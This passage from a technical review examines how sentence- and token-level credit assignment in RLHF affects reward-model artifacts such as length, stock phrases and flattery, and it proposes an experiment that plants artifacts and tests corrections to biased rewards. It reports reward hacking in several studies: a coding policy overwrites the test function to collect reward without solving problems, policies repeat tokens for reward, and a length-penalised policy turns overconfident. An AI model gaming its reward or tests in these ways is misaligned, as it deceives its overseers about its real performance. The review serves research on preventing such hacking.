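Qiu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on these sentence rewards and compared it with policies trained in other ways. A win rate above 50 per cent means the judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the sentence-trained policy.

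| Opponent | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Response-level model, one score at the end | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token-level model, token rewards | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Response-level model, sentence rewards | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence-level model, one score at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |

In the last row, the reward model and the total reward stay fixed, and only the timing of the reward changes. Sentence rewards won by a modest margin, which shrank under length control. They also led to a higher reward than the single score after the same amount of training, so finer credit sped up learning. However, the weights $w_i$ depend on the finished response, so this method can introduce the hindsight bias described earlier.

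Qiu and colleagues don't report average lengths, but the win rates are indirect evidence of them. Controlling for length usually lowers the win rate of the policy with longer answers. Here it nearly erased the sentence-level policy's lead over the response-level policy and enlarged its lead over the token-level policy. This suggests that the response-level policy gave the shortest answers and the token-level policy the longest, whereas token rewards gave the shortest answers in the Phi3-mini experiment. Qiu and colleagues describe the token-level method as summing token scores to get the response's reward, which could encourage longer answers.

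They also tested a sentence-level model closer to Yin and colleagues' design, which gives a score at the end of each sentence and averages the scores. Without special markers between sentences, the policy trained with this model beat response-level reward 57.6 per cent of the time, but only 49.8 per cent with length control. In both studies, length accounts for the apparent advantage of averaged sentence scores over response-level reward.

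The results depended heavily on how responses were split into sentences and how the sentence scores were combined. Averaging the score changes, instead of weighting them, produced a policy that won only 24.8 per cent of comparisons with the full method. Using a weaker tool to find sentence boundaries reduced the win rate to 39 per cent. When sentence rewards perform poorly, the cause may therefore be how they were implemented.

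The policy trained on sentence rewards derived from a response-level model again did badly, barely improving on the starting model. This result is puzzling because the sentence rewards were differences between successive scores, much like those in RED, which worked well. The training algorithm may explain the difference. RED used PPO, whose value network can learn to predict errors in the scores of unfinished text and subtract them. Qiu and colleagues used an algorithm without a value network, so those errors remained as noise in every update.

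On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, the token-level model was more accurate than the response-level one on ordinary chat (94.7 against 92.3 per cent) but less accurate on difficult chat pairs (55.7 against 61.0). This pattern is consistent with the token-level model relying more on surface features, although the benchmark doesn't measure which features it used. The sentence-level model was the most accurate in both categories.

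Qiu and colleagues describe the token-trained policy's answers as wordy and inaccurate, but their examples are weak evidence. In one, they mark the token-trained policy's claim about English adults filling their own Christmas stockings as an error, but leave the same claim unmarked in the sentence-trained policy's answer. They also praise the latter answer for ending with a suggestion to discuss Christmas traditions with others, which could just as well be a stock closing. All their training runs used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds.

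### Larger units of credit from one reward model

*MA-RLHF* (2024), an older experiment, kept the response-level reward model fixed and varied how many tokens shared an advantage. Its version of PPO treats a run of $n$ tokens as one action and gives a single reward at the end of the response. This is ordinary PPO when $n=1$, and a large enough $n$ makes the whole response one action.

When policies were trained to summarize Reddit posts, every larger unit earned more reward than single tokens. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, the reward rose from 0.84 for single tokens to 1.41 for units of five tokens. Treating the whole summary as one action earned the most reward, but GPT-4 rated the five-token version higher than this one for relevance, coherence and consistency. This is limited evidence against the idea that finer credit always makes a policy exploit the reward model more, because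 GPT-4 compared only 50 examples and the results don't include summary lengths.

PPO's settings may also explain part of the gain. *MA-RLHF* used $\lambda = 0.95$, and the preferred summaries in its data averaged 35 tokens. If the value network has learned nothing yet, the first of 35 tokens receives $0.95^{34}$, or 17 per cent, of the final reward. If those tokens are grouped into seven units of five, the first unit receives $0.95^{6}$, or 74 per cent. Larger units thus pass more of the reward back to early tokens, but raising $\lambda$ might do the same with single tokens.

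In the *MA-RLHF* experiment on WebGPT questions, policies learned to repeat tokens for a higher reward, and training had to stop early. The paper doesn't compare when the repetition began under each unit of reward, though that comparison would have tested amplification directly.

### Partial credit in a coding task

"Dense reward" can also mean partial credit for a whole response. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared two rewards for programming problems. One gave credit only if the code passed every test, and the other scored the code by the share of tests it passed. Both gave each response a single score, so the experiment varied how finely the reward measured success, not which parts of the response received credit. Both rewards were based on tests of correctness rather than preferences.

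Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO in an environment where the policy could overwrite the function that ran the tests and collect the reward without solving the problem. They used ten random seeds for each setting. Policies discovered this loophole at about the same time with and without partial credit. With partial credit, they began to exploit it regularly slightly later, although the difference was not statistically significant. This delay occurred because the first 50 exploits had a smaller average advantage under partial credit. Partial credit rewarded honest attempts that passed some of the tests, which probably raised the group's average reward and made cheating stand out less.

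By the end of training, the two rewards led to nearly the same amount of cheating, with slightly better performance under partial credit.

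## Collecting feedback that marks the exact words at fault

The segment and sentence rewards in the last section all came from comparisons of whole responses, and dividing such a score more finely adds no information about what annotators preferred. Annotators can add that information by correcting an answer or marking the words at fault. If they mark only the wrong fact, there is no reason to credit or penalize the greeting before it. Such feedback is the best reason to expect finer credit assignment to reduce artifacts instead of amplifying them.

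### Pairs that differ in one edit

Suppose the policy writes "Certainly! The capital of Australia is Sydney" and an annotator changes "Sydney" to "Canberra". The corrected answer becomes the winner of a preference pair and the original becomes the loser. Both answers open with "Certainly" and have the same length, so neither feature can explain the result. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $f_k$, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on

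$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k(y_w) - f_k(y_l)\big],$$

and training on this pair changes only the weights of features that differ, here the city. An ordinary pair might instead set "Certainly! The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city" against "Sydney". The keyword, the length and the fact would then all predict the winner, and all three would gain weight.

With DPO, a single edit also concentrates the credit without token rewards. The words before the edit have the same log-ratios in both answers, so they cancel when the loss subtracts one answer's total from the other's. Only the edited words and the text after them can affect the difference.

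The same cancellation prevents these pairs from correcting an existing bias. If a reward model has already learned from other data to score answers higher when they contain "Certainly", pairs in which both answers contain the word won't change that. Removing the bias requires pairs in which someone deletes the word and annotators like the answer just as much. Corrections can also create a new spurious correlation. If annotators fix most errors by deleting a sentence, the preferred answer is usually shorter, and the reward model can learn to prefer brevity.

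Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, applied the idea to models that describe images. They separate the differences between two answers into three kinds: behaviour people truly prefer, shallow bias such as more frequent use of certain words, and random variation in wording. A ranking of whole answers mixes all three, while the difference between an answer and its corrected version should mostly reflect the preferred behaviour. Annotators rewrote the hallucinated parts, those that didn't match the image, in answers to about 1,400 prompts. The annotated answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

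Their version of DPO replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|.$$

Here $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ are the corrected ones, and $\gamma = 5$ makes each corrected token count five times as much as an unchanged one. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer answers from getting larger totals, the problem Lu and colleagues found in ordinary DPO.

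Human checkers found hallucinations in 74.7 per cent of the original model's answers to 146 test questions and 55.5 per cent of the trained model's. GPT-4's rating of how informative the answers were rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on one benchmark, so the trained model didn't reduce hallucinations simply by avoiding claims. The model's score for detailed descriptions on another benchmark fell from 79.7 to 75.3.

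### Marking errors by type

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, from earlier in 2023, Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark errors in answers to factual questions. The annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and facts that the supplied passages contradicted or didn't support, and they noted missing information. They often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but two annotators agreed 83 per cent of the time on whether a clause contained a relevance error, and 92 per cent of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore used clauses and sentences as the units of reward.

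They trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model gives each clause −1 if it finds an error and +1 if it doesn't, and the factuality model does the same for sentences. The completeness model gives one score for the whole answer. PPO uses a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues had the same annotators choose between whole answers, which also took about six minutes per question, and trained an ordinary reward model on those choices. In a human evaluation on 200 questions, the policy trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors and gave more complete answers than the policy trained on preferences. The preference-trained policy wrote more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting model, as one would expect if it had learned an artifact.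 Overall, annotators preferred the policy trained on marked errors for 30.5 per cent of questions and the preference-trained policy for 24.5 per cent, with ties on the rest. That gap is 12 questions and could be due to chance.

Removing the reward models one at a time shows that each affects length. ROUGE, in the last column, measures overlap with a human-written answer.

| Reward models used | Average length | Sentences scored as factual | ROUGE |
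|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 96.7 | 73.5% | 43.1 |
| All three | 101.8 | 82.5% | 44.3 |
| Without relevance | 179.3 | 77.1% | 38.5 |
| Without factuality | 78.1 | 64.0% | 43.2 |
| Without completeness | 93.9 | 79.9% | 43.6 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. The weights help explain why, since a true but irrelevant one-clause sentence earns 0.5 points for factuality and loses 0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2. Raising the relevance weight to 0.4 halves that gain, and in a separate experiment it cut the average length from 99 to 75. Lowering the weight to 0.2 increased the length to 110. The full system's moderate length therefore comes from balancing opposing biases, and other weights could produce much longer or shorter answers from the same annotations.

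When training the relevance model, Wu and colleagues also discarded most marks shorter than five words, because they usually carried little information or came from very strict annotators. This removes noise, but it would also remove a mark covering only "Certainly!"

### When response-level credit rewards saying less

A policy can also reduce its errors by making fewer claims. If an image description contains five claims and one is false, a negative response-level advantage makes the four true claims less likely too. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) studied this shortcut using labels for which of 160 kinds of object appear in each of 5,000 images, so its rewards measure correctness rather than preference. An AI judge produced the labels, and people checked samples of them.

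Long and colleagues used these labels to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with GRPO, its variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and their own method, SCAPO, which gives each clause a separate reward. SCAPO penalizes clauses that contain a hallucinated object, rewards clauses that name objects correctly, and slightly penalizes clauses without any objects. The score in the table is high only if a description avoids hallucinations and covers most of the objects in the image.

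| Training | AMBER benchmark | COCO images, with the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 33.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 47.4 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 78.7 |

All three response-level methods made the descriptions worse than before training, while SCAPO improved them. Finer credit works against the artifact here, which is brevity. But SCAPO also penalizes clauses without objects, which directly discourages vague text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. A comparison with a model trained on the sum of the same clause rewards, given as one score per response, would isolate it.

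### Turning written critiques into token rewards

People often explain in words what is wrong with an answer. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique of each response and quote its good and poor phrases. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce both the critique and the quotations. During PPO, each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and all other tokens get 0.

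The table compares this with PPO that uses one score per response. In the "phrases only" version, GPT-4o marks phrases without first reasoning about the answer and writing a critique.

| Task and measure | Starting model | Response-level PPO | Text2Grad, phrases only | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, average share solved | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
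| Chat, AlpacaEval | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

The full version of Text2Grad did best on every task, but the version that made its marks without a critique did worse on code and chat than PPO with response-level reward. Both versions use the same kind of token reward, so the quality of the marks must account for the difference between them. The comparison with PPO can't separate the effect of token-level reward from the effect of feedback quality, because PPO's reward model learned from preference pairs (or, for code, from test results), while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's critiques.

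Denser marks didn't help either. When Wang and colleagues had individual tokens in the summaries labelled, about 70 per cent received a label, mostly verbs and function words. The model trained on these labels had a ROUGE-L score of 0.196, almost exactly the same as the starting model. Training on phrases marked by people gave 0.286, nearly as high as training on phrases marked by GPT-4o.

A critic may also mark words that stand out instead of the words that decided its judgement. In one of the paper's examples, the critic faults a summary for leaving out a writer's fear of rejection, but marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor phrases. An omission has no words to mark. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring completeness for the whole answer.

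The trained reward model adds errors of its own. On the chat data, GPT-4o had also marked as poor only 46 per cent of the tokens that the reward model did, and the reward model found only 22 per cent of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. Human checkers approved 82 per cent of the annotations, but they judged whether the critique justified the marks. A better test of whether a mark is decisive would be to replace only the marked words and ask annotators to compare the two versions. A critic that favours flattery would still pass this test, since removing the flattery would lower its rating. Training on its marks would then teach the policy which flattering words to use.

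### Locating credit with a checker

When a program can check the answer, the information it uses can also help decide which tokens get credit. MRTPO, the method described earlier from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (October 2026), gives more credit to the tokens whose predictions depend on that information. The main baseline, GDPO, computes each reward's advantage the same way but spreads it evenly over the response.

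MRTPO raised average accuracy on database queries from 71.6 to 73.2 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model. On tool calls, it mostly sped up learning. After ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with MRTPO used the required format in 97 per cent of test cases, compared with 2 per cent under GDPO. The two methods reached similar final accuracy.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, MRTPO produced responses to the database questions that were 40 per cent shorter than GDPO's. The paper attributes this to reasoning that doesn't affect the query receiving less credit. This supports the idea that locating credit can remove filler, at least when a checker defines success. MRTPO can't locate a reward for length itself, and the paper warns that more efficient optimisation makes a badly specified reward easier to optimise.

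*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai et al., July 2026) applies a similar idea to overthinking. Models that reason at length sometimes reach the right answer, doubt it and end with a wrong one. Suppose a model finds the right answer at token 400 and abandons it by token 1,000. GRPO makes all 1,000 tokens less likely. The paper's method, DASH, checks each intermediate answer against the known solution. It gives the first 400 tokens a small positive advantage and the next 600 a negative one that becomes more negative towards the end.

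Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 58.1 to 59.5 per cent, although accuracy on one of them, AIME 2025, fell from 50.3 to 47.5 per cent. DASH's segment credit also reduced two habits associated with overthinking. Phrases that abandon an approach became 41 per cent less common and hedging 14 per cent less common, but the average length of the reasoning didn't change.

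### Better information or finer credit?

Several of these studies include a comparison that changes how training assigns credit and keeps everything else, including the feedback, the same or nearly the same. Only Yu and colleagues' comparison uses preference pairs. The others get their feedback from a toxicity classifier or from programs that check database queries.

| Study | Measure | Coarser credit | Finer credit |
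|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Answers with hallucinations | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Toxicity of generated text | 0.130 | 0.081 |
| *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* | Accuracy on database queries | 71.6% | 73.2% |

In the first row, ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs did almost as well as the version that gives corrected tokens extra weight, with a difference of three answers out of 146. Before using the corrections, Yu and colleagues had also trained the model on human-written answers to questions about images, and this lowered the rate from 74.7 to 65.1 per cent. Of the total reduction of 19.2 points, that training accounts for 9.6, the corrections for 7.6 and the extra weight for 2.0. The small effect of the weight makes sense, because a pair that differs in a few edits already concentrates DPO's credit on those edits and the text after them.

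The toxicity experiment gives stronger evidence for finer credit. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 using rewards from Perspective, a classifier trained on people's toxicity ratings. One policy received a single score for the finished text. The other received, after each sentence, the amount by which that sentence had reduced the toxicity score, so the two policies' total rewards differed only by a constant. Sentence rewards produced less toxic text that was nearly as fluent as the starting model's. But the two runs used separately tuned settings, including different KL penalties. Perspective also scored the final texts, so the experiment would miss any artifact that lowers Perspective's score without making the text less toxic.

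In a control for the database experiment, shuffling MRTPO's weights among the tokens of each response lowered accuracy to 71.0 per cent, slightly below GDPO. The benefit therefore depends on giving credit to the right tokens, not just on weighting tokens unevenly.

Long and colleagues instead kept SCAPO's clause-level credit and changed the labels. On AMBER, the starting model mentioned 64.0 per cent of the objects it should have. Training raised this to 66.1 per cent with the standard COCO labels and to 73.2 per cent with the new, denser labels, while hallucination rates stayed within 0.3 points of each other. Most of the gain in coverage came from the extra labels.

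DASH's segment credit also depended on a higher response-level reward for wrong solutions that had contained the right answer at some point. When Lee and colleagues removed this partial reward but kept the segment credit, the average accuracy of the GRPO-based version of DASH fell from 57.5 to 54.6 per cent, below the 57.0 per cent of plain GRPO.

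## Testing for amplification and correcting a biased reward

Nobody seems to have planted a known artifact in preference data, trained a reward model on it, and then changed only how training divides the score. The design proposed below combines pieces of such an experiment from separate studies. It could also test whether a correction to a biased reward still works under finer-grained credit assignment.

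### Planting an artifact of known strength

The experimenter needs a measure of quality that the artifact can't affect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and trained policies using the proxies as the reward. They then treated the gold score as the true quality of each policy's responses.

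A test for amplification could use the same arrangement and add the artifact after the gold model has labelled the pairs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, planted an artifact in human preference data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 per cent of preferred responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, it is then the preferred one 16 times out of 17, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the phrase adds $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 points. Smaller differences plant weaker artifacts:

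| Preferred and rejected responses with the phrase | Win rate when only one has it | Points the phrase adds |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 65% and 35% | 78% | 1.24 |
| 80% and 20% | 94% | 2.77 |

The weakest version is about as strong as "Certainly" in the earlier example. Yang and colleagues used only the strongest, and only to test reward models, not to train policies. When they added the phrase at random to 30 per cent of test responses, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on dialogue pairs was 59.2 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent with no phrase planted. Only 42 per cent of such test pairs have the phrase in just one response. If the reward model had judged those pairs by the phrase alone and the rest as accurately as before, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 62 per cent, so it probably also learned less about the rest of the response.

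A phrase is a local artifact. Contractions, such as "don't" for "do not", could serve as a spread-out one, since a script can insert, count and remove them. Rewriting whole responses to use contractions, at the same rates as in the table, would give the two artifacts equal total value, but the contractions' value would be spread across many words. Length is a poor artifact to plant because longer answers may really be better, though the experimenter should still record it. The script would remove the phrase and write out the contractions before the gold model scores a policy's answers, in case either raises its scores.

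### Changing only how training divides the score

For each artifact and strength, a single preference-trained reward model would score every policy's responses. The policies would share the same PPO settings, prompts and starting model, and would differ only in how the score is divided.

| Division of the score | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| One score at the end | The baseline |
| Even split | The effect of receiving reward earlier |
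| Differences between partial scores, as in RED | Token credit without hindsight |
| Shapley values, as in SCAR | Token credit computed from the finished response |
| Shapley values, shuffled within each response | The effect of uneven rewards in the wrong places |

Shuffling reassigns the token rewards to random tokens while keeping their total and spread. Averaged over many shuffles, each token gets the same reward as under the even split, so any difference between the shuffled and even-split runs comes from noise. If Shapley values increase the artifact and their shuffled version doesn't, the cause is where they place the reward.

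The phrase should open the response in some runs and close it in others, because the even split favours early tokens. Repeating some runs with $\lambda = 1$ would also help, because this removes PPO's early bias towards immediate rewards. With three artifacts (an opening phrase, a closing phrase and contractions), three strengths, five divisions and eight seeds, the main experiment needs 360 runs, which is feasible with small models. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,668 runs completed in 1,468 GPU-hours. Shapley values would need more compute, since they require many extra scores per response.

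### Why equal training steps mislead

At equal training steps, faster learning can look like amplification, and the problem gets worse once a policy has begun to over-optimise its reward. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

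$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data ($\beta$ is not the KL penalty here). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, so that the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and a gold score of 1.8. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A method that moves twice as fast would therefore be at 80 nats when the slower one reaches the peak, and its gold score would have fallen to 1.1. Both methods follow the same curve, yet a comparison at equal steps makes the faster one look harmful.

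Singh and colleagues saw a large gap of this kind when they trained on maths problems with a dense reward, which estimates each segment's value by sampling continuations and counting how many reach the correct answer. With a high weight on this reward, the policy's KL divergence was about 30 times that of low-weight runs after the same number of iterations. Its accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent, while its response length stayed within 1 per cent of that in the low-weight runs. The result shows how much two runs can differ after equal training, but it isn't evidence about preference artifacts because the reward came from correctness labels.

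Equal KL divergence is a better but imperfect basis for comparison. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare the amount of optimisation across different algorithms. Some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting either reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a lot. For example, picking the best of 1,000 samples requires only about 6 nats of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning needs far more for a similar gain. Finer-grained and response-level credit could also need different amounts for a similar gain. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so it tends to be higher for a policy that writes longer answers.

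The experimenter should therefore also compare the policies at equal proxy reward, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This works because every way of dividing the reward keeps the same total. If two policies earn the same proxy reward and one uses the phrase more, that policy gets less of its reward from anything else.

Each comparison also needs to be run at several KL levels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that policies with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length, so a single early checkpoint could exaggerate an artifact. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove, in a simplified model, that the quality gain from $M$ preference comparisons and a KL budget $K$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. As a rule of thumb for the highest KL level, doubling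 the preference data therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats more KL divergence. The rule fitted their experiments well, but they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of using reinforcement learning, which needs more KL divergence for the same gain.

### The amplification ratio

Let $\Delta A$ be the gain in the artifact and $\Delta Q$ the gain in quality, both measured from the starting model. At a given KL divergence, the amplification ratio is

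$$\rho = \frac{\Delta A_{\text{fine}}/\Delta Q_{\text{fine}}}{\Delta A_{\text{response}}/\Delta Q_{\text{response}}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means finer credit amplifies the artifact. Suppose response-level training adds 200 tokens for a 10-point gain in quality, or 20 tokens per point, while finer credit adds 240 tokens for a 16-point gain, or 15 tokens per point. The ratio is 15/20, or 0.75, so finer credit does not amplify the artifact even though it produces longer answers.

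Based on the gains in the earlier bridge example, the ratio for the friendly closing line should start at 0.5 under the even split and 2 with Shapley values. If the friendly line opened the response instead, the ratio under the even split would be 3.

Noise in the quality scores can easily hide a difference of this size. If each quality gain in the length example has a standard error of 2 points, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.47 to 1.19, even if length is measured perfectly. Using four times as many seeds would narrow the interval to 0.60 to 0.94. Singh and colleagues used up to 60 seeds per comparison to measure differences of about one percentage point.

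The ratio is unreliable when quality barely changes or falls. If fine credit added 240 tokens and lowered quality by 2 points, the ratio would be −6, which is below 1 even though the result is worse on both measures. If quality fell under both methods, the two minus signs would cancel and the ratio would look normal. The ratio can also hide amplification once an artifact reaches its limit. When both policies open every answer with the phrase, their artifact gains are equal, so the ratio depends only on their quality gains.

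In these cases it is better to plot quality against the artifact for many checkpoints. *ODIN* (2024), a study of length bias, compares training methods this way. It varies the training settings and plots each method's best win score at each average length. A method is better if its curve is higher at the same length. For a planted phrase, the share of answers containing it would replace length.

### Studies that come close

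Several experiments have used part of this design. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues divided a fixed score in different ways, including evenly, but they planted no artifact. Qiu and colleagues compared sentence rewards with a single score from the same preference-trained model, but used one random seed. Zhang and colleagues planted a formatting bias and tracked whether it carried over to policies, but all the policies learned from response-level scores. Wong and colleagues counted how often policies cheated, over ten seeds, but their "dense" reward was partial credit for a whole program.

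Singh and colleagues come closest in method. They fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons before running each study, and they compared dense and response-level rewards at equal updates, equal numbers of generated tokens and equal training time. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dense reward led by 1.5 points of accuracy at equal updates but trailed by 14.3 at equal tokens and 7.8 at equal training time, because 91 per cent of the tokens it generated were in continuations that weren't used for training. Dividing an existing score doesn't require such continuations, so not every dense reward has this overhead.

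They also used shuffled rewards as a control when checking whether an update points in the direction that improves accuracy. The update from the original dense reward agreed closely with an independent estimate of that direction (a cosine of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the update from the shuffled reward showed no agreement (−0.01). A similar check could show, before any policy training, whether a way of dividing the score reinforces a planted phrase more than quality. Singh and colleagues found that a related test ranked their dense rewards correctly but overestimated the resulting accuracy by about one to two points, so it can help choose which methods to train but can't replace training.

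### Removing an artifact from the reward

A developer who knows that the reward model favours an artifact can correct the score. *ODIN* does this for length by giving the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the preferences, while an additional loss pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and makes the length output's correlation high. Policy training then uses only the quality output. With both PPO and a simpler algorithm, this gave better answers at the same length than an ordinary reward model, and it also outperformed a fixed penalty per token.

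However, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that *ODIN*'s method failed to prevent reward hacking in their PPO runs. Limiting how much reward any response could receive did help. They subtract the score of a reference response and pass the difference through the logistic function $\sigma$, which gives the predicted chance of beating the reference. This chance can't exceed 1, so raising an already high score adds little reward. The limit reduces the damage from all artifacts, but it doesn't make the reward model prefer better answers.

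Post-hoc calibration corrects a reward model's scores without retraining it. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat each score as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by fitting a smooth curve of score against length, then subtract it. Across 33 reward models, this raised average performance on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.11 points. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so if longer answers are better, it removes some of that quality from the score too. They tested its effect on policies by relabelling data for DPO, so they didn't test whether a policy trained continually against the corrected score would learn new ways to raise it.

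Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested the calibration on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and two of the five models chose worse answers after calibration. The calibration curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers, while training compares answers to the same prompt. Mechanistic reward shaping, the correction from Fein and colleagues, reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models.

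Calibration can also fail on smaller units. Zheng and colleagues applied response-level corrections to a process reward model, and both forms of Huang and colleagues' method were among those that did badly. That model had learned from correctness labels, so the same might not happen with segment scores learned from preferences.

All these corrections except Fu and colleagues' limit require someone to identify the artifact first. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by dividing the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computing the reward from the causal part alone. They also train a second predictor to infer the preferences from the non-causal part, and train the representation to make that predictor fail.

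On the data with the planted phrase, this model reached 70.6 per cent accuracy against the ordinary model's 59.2, only 1.7 points less than when it was trained on clean data. In ordinary dialogue training, its policy won 54.8 per cent of comparisons with the standard model's policy and lost 12.1 per cent. It is less clear why the model succeeds, because the phrase predicts the preferences and nothing in the training objective marks it as non-causal, so training could just as well put it in the part that produces the reward. Results from a related method illustrate this risk. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compress the representation to filter out irrelevant features and report better policies. When Yang and colleagues used that method to train a policy on maths, accuracy on the main benchmarks fell from the starting model's 66.9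 per cent to 48.0 per cent.

### When the pressure moves to another artifact

Removing one artifact can make a policy exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the Skywork Llama reward model. They subtracted a fixed number of points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran four seeds at each setting. After training, they asked each policy trivia questions and had it estimate how likely its answer was to be right.

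| Measure | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended without changing multiple-choice accuracy. But with the heavier penalty, the policy got many more trivia questions wrong and became more confident. Training without a penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence near the starting model's, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

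Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model scoring hedged answers lower than confident ones, as reward models tend to do. A length penalty also discourages qualifications, so the policy can earn more reward by sounding sure. The evidence for this is incomplete because they didn't measure whether confidence earned more reward after the penalty. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, whereas accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. The size of that fall is also uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 29 to 52 per cent. Even so, the correction would have looked successful on a benchmark that measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy.

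Other artifacts, such as flattery, are also linked to length. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people who described a conflict in which they were at fault. The answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although it didn't clearly do so in the GRPO experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the benchmark includes each response's true quality. The same reward model can have different effects on different starting models, because each policy moves towards responses that the benchmark may not contain. Telling these outcomes apart requires training policies with and without the correction, then measuring their quality and several artifacts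 besides the corrected one. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed provided all of that evidence. A correction can also shrink the scale of the scores, which has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, so comparing policies at equal KL divergence matters here too.

These policies all learned from one score per response, so the shift doesn't require finer credit. But finer credit might speed it up, because a confident opening takes only a few words while length is spread over the whole response. A developer who penalises length and then switches to token rewards could therefore see confident phrasing spread sooner. To test for this, the planted experiment should include runs that correct one artifact and leave the other in place.

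### Correcting before or after dividing the score

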